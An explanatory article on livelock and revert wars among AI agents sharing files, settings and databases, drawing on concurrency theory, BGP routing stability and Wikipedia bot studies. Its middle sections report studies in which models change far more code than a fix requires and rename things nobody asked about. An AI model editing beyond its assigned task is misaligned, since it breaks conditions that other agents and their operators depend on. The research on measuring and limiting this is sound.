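# Preventing livelock and revert wars among AI agents that edit the same files, documents and databases

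## What livelock is and why language-model agents are prone to it

Livelock is a failure of concurrent systems in which the participants keep acting but the work as a whole never finishes. Edward Ashcroft coined the word in a 1975 paper on verifying parallel programs, with an airline booking system as an example. Livelock now also affects AI agents, which are language models that use tool calls to read and change things outside themselves over many steps. Developers often run several agents at once on a shared artifact, meaning a file, document, database or running system that more than one agent can change. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on coordinating such agents, mentions a product that puts up to a hundred of them on a single job.

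Suppose two agents maintain the same software repository, and each runs every twenty minutes. Agent A is instructed to keep the payment tests passing, and those tests need a timeout of at least 60 seconds in the settings file. Agent B is instructed to keep every setting within company policy, which limits the timeout to 30 seconds.

| Time | Agent | Finds | Writes | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
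| 09:00 | A | timeout is 30, two tests fail | timeout = 60 | payment tests fixed, all pass |
| 09:10 | B | timeout is 60, above the limit | timeout = 30 | policy violation corrected |
| 09:20 | A | timeout is 30, two tests fail | timeout = 60 | payment tests fixed, all pass |
| 09:30 | B | timeout is 60, above the limit | timeout = 30 | policy violation corrected |

After ten hours, the agents have changed the file sixty times, and the timeout is 30 again. They have also filed sixty reports of success, each of which was true when the agent wrote it.

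### Livelock, deadlock, starvation and revert wars

Oracle's Java tutorials illustrate livelock with two people who meet in a corridor. Each steps aside to let the other pass, but they move to the same side, so both step back and block each other again. Both keep moving, but they are "too busy responding to each other to resume work".

In a deadlock, by contrast, agents stop because each waits for something another holds. If A has reserved the settings file and needs the test file, while B has reserved the test file and needs the settings file, both wait forever. To an operator, livelocked agents appear to be working because they keep producing edits, messages and bills, whereas deadlocked agents stop producing output.

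Starvation occurs when one agent never gets its turn while others make progress. An agent that needs the settings file to stay unchanged for ten minutes will starve if other agents edit it every five minutes as they complete their own work. Lecture slides from the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) describe livelock as mutual starvation, an endless "after you", and give symmetrical strategies as its typical cause. The people in the corridor keep blocking each other because both follow the same rule at the same time.

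A revert war is a livelock in which agents repeatedly undo each other's changes to an artifact, as A and B do with the timeout. Livelock can also occur without an artifact. In an experiment by Bau Lab (2026), someone told two agents to respond to each other's messages, and the exchange ran for about an hour before both agents shut down the scheduled jobs that kept it going. A conventional program caught in such a loop has no comparable way to notice that the exchange is pointless, but the agents were slow to stop, and running two models for that long costs money.

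Some recent work uses "livelock" more loosely. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) counts an episode as livelock when a single agent keeps repeating its tool calls. That is a fault within one agent, whereas livelock between agents can arise even when each agent is working correctly.

### Safety and liveness

The theory of concurrent programs divides requirements into safety and liveness properties, terms that go back to Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). A safety property (the term is unrelated to AI safety) states that something will not happen. For a shared document, one such property is "no agent ever overwrites an edit it has not read." A liveness property states that something must happen, such as "the document is eventually complete." A few years later, Owicki and Lamport's *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*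 described liveness as the assertion that execution eventually reaches some desirable state.

Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction precise in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. If a program stops, its last state repeats forever.

- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. The bad thing happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards repairs it.
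- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation β such that the whole sequence αβ lies in P. However badly things have gone so far, the good thing can still happen.

They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a full specification of what agents should do generally has both parts.

Deadlock and livelock look alike, but avoiding them requires different kinds of property. Alpern and Schneider count freedom from deadlock as a safety property, because a deadlock happens at a specific moment, when the circle of waiting closes. Freedom from livelock, like freedom from starvation, is a liveness property. The Danish slides make the same point informally, saying that livelock, unlike deadlock, allows an escape.

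No finite log can prove a livelock, since the agents might settle at the next step. Setting a deadline solves this problem. "The task finishes within two hours" is a safety property, because a log can show the minute at which the deadline passed with the task unfinished. However, a deadline will sometimes count a slow run as a failure when it would have finished.

A system can satisfy every safety requirement by doing nothing, because agents that never write can't corrupt a file. Protection against bad edits therefore doesn't ensure that work gets done, and rules that make agents more cautious about writing can make progress less likely.

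### How an agent differs from a database transaction

Database designers have handled concurrent access for decades. Their basic unit is the transaction, a short program that reads and writes some records and takes effect either completely or not at all. An agent also reads and writes shared data, but it differs from a transaction in several ways.

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes the loop that drives it. The model receives a prompt, produces text or requests tool calls, receives the results, and repeats until it answers without requesting a tool. In Anthropic's example, the agent's task is to fix failing tests. It runs the tests and finds three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again, and reports that all three now pass. Between reading the files and making the edit, the model runs inference, the computation that produces its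 next output. The final message describes the last test run, and the loop does not include another check of the file after that run.

The most obvious difference is time. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper arguing that multi-agent systems should prioritize concurrency control, puts inference at seconds to minutes and tool execution at milliseconds. Lyu and colleagues add that a whole agent task may last hours or days. Throughout that time, other agents can change what the agent has read.

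Agents are also more exposed to conflicting changes because they read so widely. A typical database query names the tables it touches, but agents search entire repositories and list every object in a cluster, and nobody can say beforehand which of those readings will matter to the plan. For a rough estimate, suppose that other agents change any given file once every 100 minutes on average, at random and independent moments. The chance that one file changes within t minutes is then 1 − e^(−t/100). That is less than one in a million for a transaction lasting five milliseconds, and about 5% for an agent that spends five minutes between reading and writing. If the agent relies on twenty files, the chance that at least one has changed is 1 − e^(−20·5/100), or 63%. Many such changes are harmless. Lyu and colleagues give the example of another agent appending a line to a log that the first agent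 happened to scan. But a mechanism that only compares versions cannot distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones.

Old readings also persist, because everything an agent reads stays unchanged in its context, the text that the model receives at each step. An agent that once read a timeout of 30 will keep treating 30 as the value until a newer reading enters its context. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a partial correction, in which the software adds a note when a file the agent read earlier changes on disk. A row in a remote database or the state of a running service can still change without any such note.

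Many databases can hold back a transaction's changes until it commits, or undo them if it fails. When an agent changes a live server, however, the change takes effect immediately, and other agents may act on it before the first agent has finished. Claude Code takes snapshots of files before editing them, but these do not cover databases, outside services or deployments.

A language model's output also varies from run to run. A database that restarts a transaction runs the same code again, whereas an agent that starts over may choose another plan and edit other files. This randomness does not reliably break ties like the one between two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents built on one model started together, and 18 of them gave a new branch of the code the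 same name. Anthropic expects more variety where agents have different backgrounds, but copies of one model with similar prompts come close to the symmetry that causes livelock.

Finally, a database enforces its rules on transactions, but an instruction such as "leave the settings file alone" is only text in the model's context, and the model may not follow it. When the context fills up, Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may disappear. A rule is more reliable when ordinary code outside the model enforces it, since that code can reject a forbidden tool call before it runs.

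### Stale reads and serial order

A stale read is something an agent read earlier and still relies on after it has changed. *Position* gives an example in which one agent reads a file of helper functions and starts writing a program that calls one of them. Meanwhile, another agent renames that function. Each edit is correct in isolation, but the program fails as soon as it starts because it calls a function by a name that no longer exists.

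Lyu and colleagues recorded a failure that was harder to notice on a live Kubernetes cluster, a system that runs software services across many machines. A faulty update had left three services on a bad image (the packaged software that a service runs). Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a canary for one of the three, called geo. A canary is a copy of a service that later takes a small share of live traffic. A listed the services before the canary existed, so its repair list contained only the original three. At 4.5 seconds B read which image geo was using, and at 6.1 seconds it created the canary with that image. At 8.2 seconds A repaired the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, although the canary was still on the bad image. A's closing check listed the canary, but A judged it to be outside the incident. The fault would trigger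 no alarm until the next release sent users to the canary.

A run is serializable if its result matches some serial order, meaning an order in which the agents could have run one after another. If A runs first, B copies a repaired image. If B runs first, A finds four faulty services and repairs them all. The canary ends on the good image in both orders, so the actual outcome matches neither and the run is not serializable. Lyu and colleagues require that each agent saw what it would have seen at its place in the order, and that the final state is the one that order produces.

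How often agents interfere with each other in practice is uncertain. Lyu and colleagues cite an audit of more than 200 multi-agent runs that attributed over a third of failures to misalignment between agents, but that category includes many problems other than clashes over shared data. On their own ten workloads, which involve heavy contention, agents with no coordination passed only 13% of trials. *Position* argues that current benchmarks cannot separate failures of ability from failures of concurrency. Neither paper estimates how often livelock occurs in everyday use.

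Agents can livelock even when their edits are serializable. In the timeout example, each agent wakes, reads the current value, writes a new one and finishes before the other begins. There are no stale reads, and the whole day's edits happen in serial order. The agents still undo each other's changes because neither accepts the value the other writes.

### One-off tasks and standing goals

Whether such a conflict dies out depends partly on when the agents stop. A one-off task ends once the agent has done it, whatever happens to the artifact afterwards. With a standing goal, the agent keeps checking a condition and restores it whenever it no longer holds.

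People commonly give agents both one-off tasks and standing goals. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide to Claude Code, describes a command for one-off tasks that keeps the agent working until it meets a stated goal or reaches a set number of turns, for example raising a web page's performance score to 90 with at most five tries. Another command sets a standing goal by repeating a prompt at an interval, such as every five minutes, to check a proposed code change and fix any failing tests. It ends when someone cancels it or the work is complete, for instance when the change is merged into the main code. The guide also describes routines that run until someone turns them off, even though each job within them ends. A routine that keeps enforcing a condition is therefore a standing goal with no natural end.

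Agents with one-off tasks can still conflict. Two agents that test their work before stopping may overwrite each other several times while both are running. The conflict ends once one of them finishes, though the work of the agent that finished first may be lost. Remedies that change the agents' timing, such as locks and random delays, therefore suit one-off tasks, because they only need to give each agent enough uninterrupted time to finish.

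Agents with standing goals never finish, so locking the file during each turn doesn't end the conflict. If A and B each held the settings file exclusively for their whole turn, the table above would be the same. When one agent has a standing goal and the other has a one-off task, the agent that keeps checking tends to prevail. If A had been given a one-off task, it would have set the timeout to 60 at 09:00, reported that the tests passed, and stopped. Ten minutes later B would have restored 30, and the tests would have stayed broken with no agent assigned to look at them.

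## Why correctly specified agents undo each other

Whether the agents' edits settle depends on each agent's acceptable set and repair rule. The acceptable set contains all the states of the artifact that the agent would leave alone. The repair rule determines what the agent writes when it finds the artifact in any other state. In the settings file described above, agent A accepts any timeout of 60 seconds or more and otherwise writes 60, while agent B accepts any timeout of 30 seconds or less and otherwise writes 30.

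Let X be the set of all states the artifact can be in. Agent i has an acceptable set Sᵢ within X and a repair rule rᵢ. The rule leaves a state s unchanged if s is in Sᵢ, so rᵢ(s) = s, and otherwise changes it to some state in Sᵢ. The agent does its job correctly, because its own condition always holds after its turn. A state is stable if every agent leaves it alone, so the set of stable states is S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ.

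An agent with a standing goal keeps the same acceptable set, while an agent with a one-off task accepts anything in X once it finishes.

An endless exchange of edits between such agents has one of three causes:

- **Bad timing.** Some serial order would satisfy everyone, but the agents interfere with each other when they run together.
- **Overshooting repairs.** A stable state exists, but the agents' repairs jump past it, even when they take turns.
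- **Incompatible goals.** No stable state exists.

Of these, locks and delays can cure only bad timing.

### Bad timing

In an example from Lyu and colleagues, agent A's task is to set the number x to half of y, and agent B's is to set y to half of x. Suppose both numbers start at 64. If A runs first, it sets x to 32, and B then sets y to 16. If B runs first, it sets y to 32, and A then sets x to 16. Either way, the run ends after two writes.

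Now suppose the agents run at the same time, and software notifies each agent whenever the other changes a number it has read. Lyu and colleagues consider this arrangement because it seems a natural way to fix stale reads. A notified agent corrects any work the new value has made wrong.

| Round | A reads y | A writes x | B reads x | B writes y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 32 | 64 | 32 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
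| 3 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

After k rounds both numbers equal 64/2ᵏ, and with exact arithmetic the run never ends. If the agents use whole numbers and round down, both numbers reach zero in the seventh round and the agents stop, but neither serial order produces two zeros. Making the agents take turns doesn't help either, because each write still reopens the other agent's task. A writes 32, B writes 16, A writes 8, and so on.

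The notifications have turned two one-off tasks into something close to standing goals. In a serial run, A accepts any change to y once it has finished. In the notified run neither agent ever finishes, so the set of states each one accepts never grows. Lyu and colleagues attribute the livelock to the lack of a rule for which agent's result the other should treat as settled. Fixing an order before the agents start prevents the livelock, because notifications then travel in only one direction.

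Whether the exchange can end depends on the wording of the tasks. If A's instruction were "keep x equal to half of y" and B's were "keep y equal to half of x", both conditions would require x = x/4, which is true only when x is zero. From a start of 64, the exchange would then never end, whatever the order of turns.

### Repairs that overshoot

In a different configuration, a program retries a failed request three times and allows T seconds for each retry. Agent A must keep total retry time within 30 seconds, so it accepts T ≤ 10 and changes any higher value to 5. Agent B looks after a slow service that needs at least 8 seconds to answer, so it accepts T ≥ 8 and changes any lower value to 20.

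If T starts at 20, its value in the file alternates between 5 and 20 for as long as the agents run, even though any value from 8 to 10 would satisfy both. Each repair is correct by the repairing agent's own standard and includes a safety margin that an engineer might well approve of. But these margins make each repair overshoot the range that both agents accept.

The exchange would end if each agent moved T only to the nearest value it accepts. A would reduce 20 to 10, and B would leave 10 alone. This works for any two overlapping ranges of a single number. If A rejects a value that B accepts, the nearest value A accepts is at the edge of the overlap, because B's range has no gaps. B therefore accepts that value too. In the example, it is enough for one agent to make these smaller repairs. If A writes 10, B leaves it alone, even if B would write 20 when making its own repairs.

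The nearest acceptable state is harder to find in code or prose than on a number line, and language models often change more than a task needs. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest fix for each, which never touched more than two lines. They then asked models to repair the functions. In one case where changing a single line would have fixed the bug, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks and handling for missing values. The one-line fix and GPT-5.4's version passed the same five tests.

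In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a model changed, on average, roughly 19.5% of a function's words and symbols beyond what the smallest fix required. Asking the model to keep as much of the original code as possible lowered this to roughly 13.1% and slightly raised the share of successful repairs. Agents that share a file could be given the same instruction with almost no drawback, though it would only reduce unnecessary changes, not eliminate them.

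Over-editing appears milder in work on whole repositories. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, analysed 7,660 successful patches from 18 models. They undid each block of changes separately and reran the task's tests to see whether the patch still worked. On a set of 500 Python tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation. About 11% of the code blocks in an average agent patch were unneeded, against 14% in developers' patches. Under a stricter check that also compared how the programs behaved, developers' patches had the smaller share of unneeded blocks.

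Goel and colleagues also found that 89% of the unneeded code blocks changed what the program did. For agents that share an artifact, this figure matters more than the previous one because each such change could break a condition that another agent maintains. Neither experiment included a second agent that would react, so they show that agents often make unneeded changes that could lead to overshooting, but not how often this results in a revert war.

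Agents may also enforce preferences that nobody wrote down. Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, had five models write functions in the Rust programming language and then make requested edits to their own and one another's versions. In 14 of 16 pairings, the four models with downloadable weights made smaller changes to their own code than to other models' code, although only seven of the differences were statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such pattern. In one edit, a small model, Olmo3 7B, renamed a variable from `tmp_dir` to `td` when the request had nothing to do with names. An agent built on another model, with a standing goal to keep the code readable, might change the name back. Unlike Zhu and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues found that asking for the smallest possible edit did not reliably shrink the changes.

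An agent's acceptable set can also change from one check to the next. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measured this with a judge, a language model that decides which of two answers is better. The judge compared the same 50 pairs of answers ten times each, with its random variation set to the minimum. Two runs on the same pair disagreed 6.4% of the time on average, and all of the disagreement came from ten of the pairs. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports another comparison in which 21.2% of the outcomes changed on an identical rerun.

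Both measurements concern choices between two answers, so an agent inspecting a document may be more or less consistent than they indicate. They do suggest that making the smallest repair has a drawback, because the result is only just acceptable and a model is most likely to change its verdict on close cases. A numerical limit such as T ≤ 10 avoids this problem if ordinary code checks it. But an agent judging whether "the introduction is clear enough" may reach a different verdict than it did an hour earlier.

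### Incompatible goals

If B's service needs at least 15 seconds to answer, A accepts only T ≤ 10 and B accepts only T ≥ 15, so every value of T is unacceptable to at least one of them. As long as both agents keep getting turns, one that rejects the current value will eventually change it. This holds regardless of the timing or size of the repairs, so no lock, delay or more careful repair rule can end the exchange. Someone has to change a goal or decide which goal takes priority.

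The guarantee for the protocol that Lyu and colleagues propose does not cover such cases. It assumes that in every serial order, each agent starts from a state in which it can do its task. If the tasks break that assumption, Lyu and colleagues classify the failure as "one of specification, not of concurrency".

Goals that conflict when agents can change only one setting may become compatible when the agents can also change a second. With three retries, a timeout of 15 seconds adds up to 45 seconds, so A rejects the file. If the agents could also reduce the retries to two, the total would be 30 seconds and both would accept it.

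Conventional software has the same problem. ESLint (2025), whose tool checks and repairs JavaScript code, describes a configuration in which one style rule forbids semicolons at the end of statements and another requires them. The tool repairs files in several passes, and earlier versions left the user with code that still contained errors. In another example, from ESLint's *Circular fixes detected …*, one rule removes a trailing comma and another puts it back in the next pass. ESLint advises removing or reconfiguring one of the rules.

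Kubernetes, the cluster software from the canary example, relies on many controllers, which are programs that each check the cluster repeatedly and push it towards a target. Liu, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Kivi*, note that these controllers have no agreed overall goal. They collected 16 reported failures that involved interactions within the system, including one on a cluster with five machines and ten pods. A pod is the unit in which Kubernetes runs a copy of a service. The configuration contained two rules about spreading the pods:

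- The numbers of pods on any two machines should differ by at most one.
- The numbers of pods on the two classes of machine, "on-demand" and "spot", should also differ by at most one.

No placement of ten pods on these five machines satisfies both rules. Spreading the pods evenly across the machines puts two on each. The machines fall into two classes of unequal size, so the closest possible class totals are four pods and six, and that difference breaks the rule for balancing the classes. The scheduler, which places pods, treated the rules as preferences and placed the pods anyway. The descheduler, which removes badly placed pods, treated them as requirements and evicted some. A third controller replaced the evicted pods, the scheduler placed the replacements, and the cycle repeated.

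### A test that tells the causes apart

The three causes need different remedies but can produce identical logs. An operator can tell them apart by experimenting on copies of the artifact as it was before the conflict began.

1. Run agent A until it finishes, with B switched off. Then run B with A switched off. Let each agent check the result again and repair anything it rejects, up to a fixed number of turns.
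2. Repeat the procedure on a fresh copy, starting with B.
3. If neither order settles, search for a state that both agents accept. Remove their permission to write, show them candidate states, and ask whether they would change anything.

| Running one at a time | Search for a state all accept | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both orders settle | Not needed | Bad timing |
| Only one order settles | Not needed | Bad timing, and the agents must run in that order |
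| Neither order settles | Finds a state | Overshooting repairs |
| Neither order settles | Tries every state and finds none | Incompatible goals |
| Neither order settles | Finds none, but is incomplete | Undecided |

In the retry example, both orders alternate between 5 and 20. If T must be a whole number from 1 to 30, the search has to check only 30 candidates. It finds 8, 9 and 10 when B needs at least 8 seconds, and nothing when B needs at least 15. The search is more reliable if the operator can run the tests or policy checks behind each goal instead of relying on the agents' opinions.

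For one-off tasks, the operator must decide beforehand whether the result has to last. The halving tasks ask for a single operation, so A is done once it has set x, and x settles whichever agent goes first. If A's one-off task was to make the tests pass, they should presumably still pass after B has finished. In that case, the second check catches a conflict that would otherwise be missed.

Larger groups need more runs, because five agents can run in 120 orders and ten in more than 3.6 million. Testing only pairs takes fewer runs but can miss a conflict. For example, one agent may accept versions 1 and 2 of a library, another 2 and 3, and a third 1 and 3. Every pair has a version in common, but no version suits all three. Testing pairs is enough when each agent accepts an unbroken range of a single number, because if every two ranges overlap, all of them share at least one value.

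Agents vary from run to run, so one clean run proves little. If each run has a 10% chance of failing, ten runs in a row will still all succeed about 35% of the time.

Software can search for these conflicts among conventional controllers, because their rules are known exactly. Kivi, a tool built by Liu and colleagues, simulates a cluster and explores every order in which its controllers might act. Each fault it reproduced in their test cases took at most three machines and six pods. The pod-spreading conflict reappeared at that size, where the same arithmetic gives two pods and four. A small copy of a shared artifact may therefore also be enough to expose a conflict between agents, although such a tool could not examine a language model's repair rule, which is not written down.

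*Unrolling Cycle to Decide Trigger Termination* notes that no procedure can decide, for every set of database triggers, whether they will ever stop. Triggers are rules that a database runs automatically when its data changes. A simple check does clear some sets. If arrows drawn from each rule to every rule it can set off never form a circle, the rules must stop. Two agents that can each break the other's condition already form a circle, so this check only clears groups in which influence runs one way.

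### Stable routes on the internet

Network researchers have proved when a closely related conflict can and can't occur. The internet consists of independently run networks that exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network ranks the available routes by its own policy, often for commercial reasons, and tells its neighbours which route it has chosen. A neighbour may then change its choice.

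*The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* (Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong, 2002) reduces this process to a mathematical problem. Each network has a ranked list of permitted paths to the same destination. An assignment gives each network one path. The assignment is stable if every network has the highest-ranked permitted path it can form by going to a neighbour and then following that neighbour's assigned path. The stable paths problem is to find a stable assignment.

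This problem can have no solution even when the policies are sensible. Suppose networks 1, 2 and 3 each have a direct link to the destination, but each prefers to go through the next network (1 through 2, 2 through 3, and 3 through 1) if that network is using its direct link.

| Network | Preferred path | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| 2 | 2 → 3 → 0 | 2 → 0 |
| 3 | 3 → 1 → 0 | 3 → 0 |

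In a stable assignment, network 1 would use either its direct link or the route through network 2. If it uses its direct link, network 3 goes through 1. Network 2 then can't go through 3, so it uses its own direct link, and network 1 would rather go through 2. If network 1 instead goes through 2, then 2 must be using its direct link. Network 3 can't go through 1, so it uses its direct link, and network 2 would rather go through 3. Neither case is stable, so the networks keep changing routes forever.

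Griffin and colleagues call this kind of circular conflict a dispute wheel. It consists of networks u₀, …, uₖ₋₁ arranged in a circle. Each uᵢ has a permitted path Qᵢ to the destination and a path Rᵢ to the next network, and it ranks the combined path RᵢQᵢ₊₁ at least as high as Qᵢ.

They proved that if a set of policies contains no dispute wheel, exactly one stable assignment exists. A simplified version of BGP always reaches it, whatever order the messages arrive in, provided that every message eventually gets processed. The guarantee also survives the failure of any number of links. The converse doesn't hold, because some sets of policies contain a dispute wheel and still have a stable assignment. Their named examples show the range of outcomes:

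| Example | Stable assignments | Can the routes keep changing for ever? |
|---|---|---|
| GOOD GADGET | One | No |
| NAUGHTY GADGET | One | Yes, under some message orders |
| DISAGREE | Two | Yes, under some message orders |
| BAD GADGET | None | Yes, always |

BAD GADGET corresponds to agents with incompatible goals. DISAGREE resembles the two people in the corridor. Each of two networks prefers to go through the other, and the outcome depends on which moves first. If both keep moving at the same time, they can switch back and forth indefinitely. Sami, Schapira and Zohar (2009) proved in *Searching for Stability in Interdomain Routing* that any network with two stable outcomes can oscillate persistently. *Exploring Multiple Converged States of Network Configurations* (2026) describes how one configuration can settle into several different states. Choosing each dispute wheel's exit router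 in advance leaves only one possible state.

Slowing the networks down doesn't resolve a dispute wheel. Griffin and colleagues concluded that route flap damping, which suppresses routes that change too often, only makes the oscillation run in "slow motion". They also acknowledged that nobody knew whether policy conflicts had caused any of the instability engineers had observed on the internet.

*Formally Verified Convergence of Policy-Rich DBF Routing Protocols* (Daggitt and Griffin, 2021) gives a computer-checked proof that routing policies always lead to a single stable outcome if they are strictly increasing, meaning that a route always becomes less attractive when it passes from one network to the next. This holds even if messages get lost, duplicated or reordered. Network designers can build this condition into the policies themselves. BGP allows policies that break it, so networks can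 get stuck in a stable state that nobody intended, and competing companies may have to coordinate by hand to leave it.

The comparison with agents is weak in several ways. Griffin and colleagues assume that every network always follows a fixed, strict ranking. An agent may judge the same file differently at different times, and its instructions rarely rank every possible state. A network also controls only its own route, whereas an agent can overwrite what another agent has just written. Agents can sometimes notice that an exchange is pointless and stop, as the two in Bau Lab's experiment eventually did.

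Networks also switch away from a working route whenever a better one appears, while an agent doesn't change anything that is already in its acceptable set. This difference limits how far the result about two stable outcomes applies to agents. *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing* (Jaggard, Schapira and colleagues, 2015) extended the result from routing to many other systems, but only where each participant follows a deterministic rule, reacts to recent events, and ignores its own current and past choices. An agent that leaves its own last edit in place fails the last condition, because what it does depends on its past choices. In the retry example, timeouts of 8, 9 and 10 are all stable, yet agents that take turns and make the smallest repair always settle.

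One finding applies directly to agents. Griffin and colleagues proved that deciding whether a stable assignment exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into routing policies. The puzzle asks whether some combination of on/off settings can satisfy a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three settings to have a given value. If each condition is the standing goal of a different agent, a combination solves the puzzle exactly when every agent accepts it. With 30 settings, an exhaustive search has to cover more than a billion combinations.

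## Detecting mutual undoing in tests and in running systems

To detect a revert war, an operator needs to compare edits with each other, which requires a log of every write with its time, author, and the text before and after. The operator can't detect one from the agents' own reports, even when they are all true, as all sixty were in the timeout example, because each report covers only one edit, and that edit worked.

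### Measuring undoing in an edit log

1. Divide the artifact into regions, such as functions, settings, paragraphs or database rows.
2. After each write, compute a fingerprint of the region. This is a hash, a short code calculated from the text. Identical texts always produce the same code, and different texts almost never do.
3. Compare the new fingerprint with those of the region's earlier versions. If it matches one, and the text was different in between, the edit has restored an old state. In doing so it has undone the edit that directly followed the restored version. Flag a revert if a different agent made that edit.
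4. For each region and each pair of agents, measure how regularly the two take turns at reverting.
5. Divide net change by total change. Total change is the number of lines added and deleted across all edits. Net change is the same count between the first version and the last.

*Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) provides a formula for the fourth step. If agent i has reverted agent j rᵢ times, and j has reverted i rⱼ times, the reverting agent could have changed at rᵢ + rⱼ − 1 points. The alternation rate is the share of those points at which it did change. A rate of 1 means the agents took strict turns, and 0 means one agent did all the reverting.

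Suppose agent A adds a 40-line block of error handling to a function, and agent B deletes it as clutter. They repeat this until A adds the block for the fifth time, in the ninth edit. In the tenth edit, B deletes 30 of the lines and writes 10 new ones, and A accepts the result. Each edit changed 40 lines, for a total of 400. The function is 20 lines longer than at the start, so the ratio of net to total lines changed is 20/400, or 0.05. Edits two to nine each restored an earlier version, so there were eight reverts, with an alternation rate of 1.

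The table shows these measures for ten edits in each of five situations, most of which come from the examples above. The last column counts the edits that made another agent's condition false.

| What happens | Returns to an earlier state | Alternation rate | Net ÷ total change | Edits that break another agent's condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents switch the timeout between 30 and 60 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
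| Two agents add and delete the error handling | 8 | 1 | 0.05 | 9 |
| Three agents cycle through versions 1, 2 and 3 of a library | 8 | 0 | 0.1 | 10 |
| One agent keeps x at half of y, another keeps y at half of x | 0 | none | 0.2 | 9 |
| One agent redrafts every line of a passage ten times | 0 | none | 0.1 | 0 |

The alternation rate misses the library conflict because each agent undoes the work of only one other agent, which never reverts it in return. Counting how often each region returns to an earlier state, regardless of which agent made the change, detects this conflict. That count misses the halving agents, which never return to an earlier state. A low ratio of net to total change identifies them, but it also flags an agent that is polishing its own draft. Counting broken conditions separates the two cases.

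Detection also depends on how the log identifies regions and authors. A fingerprint of the whole file changes whenever a third agent edits an unrelated line, which can hide a region's return to an earlier state. Line numbers shift too, so it is safer to identify a region by its function name or setting. A scheduled agent may start a new session for each run, and if the log records each session as a separate author, sixty runs would appear as sixty authors who each edited the timeout once. Recording the standing instruction behind each edit avoids this.

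### Undoing in new words

Suppose A adds a check for empty input, B deletes it, and A adds it back with different variable names. A's second version differs from its first, so their fingerprints don't match. Running a code formatter before fingerprinting removes differences in spacing and punctuation, but not in variable names or statement order. Zhu and colleagues found that language models often rewrite more than a repair needs, so agents may restore the exact earlier text less often than conventional programs do.

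The operator can catch more of these cases by looking for a test that repeatedly switches between passing and failing. If the operator runs the same tests and policy checks after every edit, the test for empty input passes, fails and passes again, however A words the code. The operator can then log which edit broke each newly failing check.

*Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking* (Silaş and Crăciun, 2026) describes a monitor that already works much like this. It replays a cluster's audit log against a written specification, compares the set of rule violations before and after each event, and raises an alert only if the event added one. Silaş and Crăciun built it to catch customers reaching one another's resources on a shared cluster, but the comparison would also suit detecting mutual undoing.

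Some tests flip between passing and failing without any edit because they depend on timing or an outside service. Rerunning a test on an unchanged version exposes these, and the monitor can then ignore them. A more serious problem is that tests cover only the conditions somebody wrote down, so no test will flip when two agents disagree about whether an introduction is clear enough. A language model could judge whether one edit undoes another, though its verdict may vary between runs.

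### The dispute over Wikipedia's bots

A return to an earlier state does not always indicate a conflict. An engineer may roll back a faulty release, and routine maintenance can cycle a page through the same few states for years. Researchers who counted reverts among Wikipedia's bots, which are conventional programs that edit pages, have disagreed over how much this matters.

Tsvetkova and colleagues fingerprinted the full text of articles after every revision in 13 language editions, covering roughly 2001 to 2010, and identified 1,549 bots. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average human reverted other humans about three times. Bots edit far more than people do, so these reverts made up only 0.2% of their edits, compared with 7.9% for humans. But bots were more likely to revert each other in both directions, which happened in 46%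 of the English bot pairs and 9% of the human pairs. They concluded that well-meaning bots "may end up in continuous disagreement", although they acknowledged that such disagreements were a small part of the bots' work.

*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) repeats the count for seven languages up to 2016 and examines what the bots were doing. It found 561,936 reverts between bots on articles, 95.8% of which came from two kinds of link maintenance.

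One kind involves redirects, pages that send readers from an alternative title to the main article. When someone renames the article, the old redirects point to the wrong title, and a bot corrects them. If someone later restores the original title, another bot changes the redirects back. The second bot then appears in the log as reverting the first. This happened with two bots working on the article about relations between Japan and the United States. Both bots were doing the same job with the same code, and any disagreement was between the people who chose the titles.

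The other kind involves links between language editions. In March 2013 a program called Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days. It was removing links that a new central database had made redundant, and Wikipedia's bot approval group had approved the job in advance.

Of the reverts, 93.9% received no revert in return on the same page. The median gap between an edit and its reversal was 62 days. Geiger and Halfaker estimated that about 0.5% of the reverts, and at most 4%, were real conflicts.

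The studies' findings differ partly because they counted different things. Tsvetkova and colleagues counted a pair of bots as reciprocating if each had reverted the other anywhere on the site, which two bots that repair thousands of redirects will almost inevitably do. Geiger and Halfaker looked for an exchange on a single page, which is much closer to a revert war.

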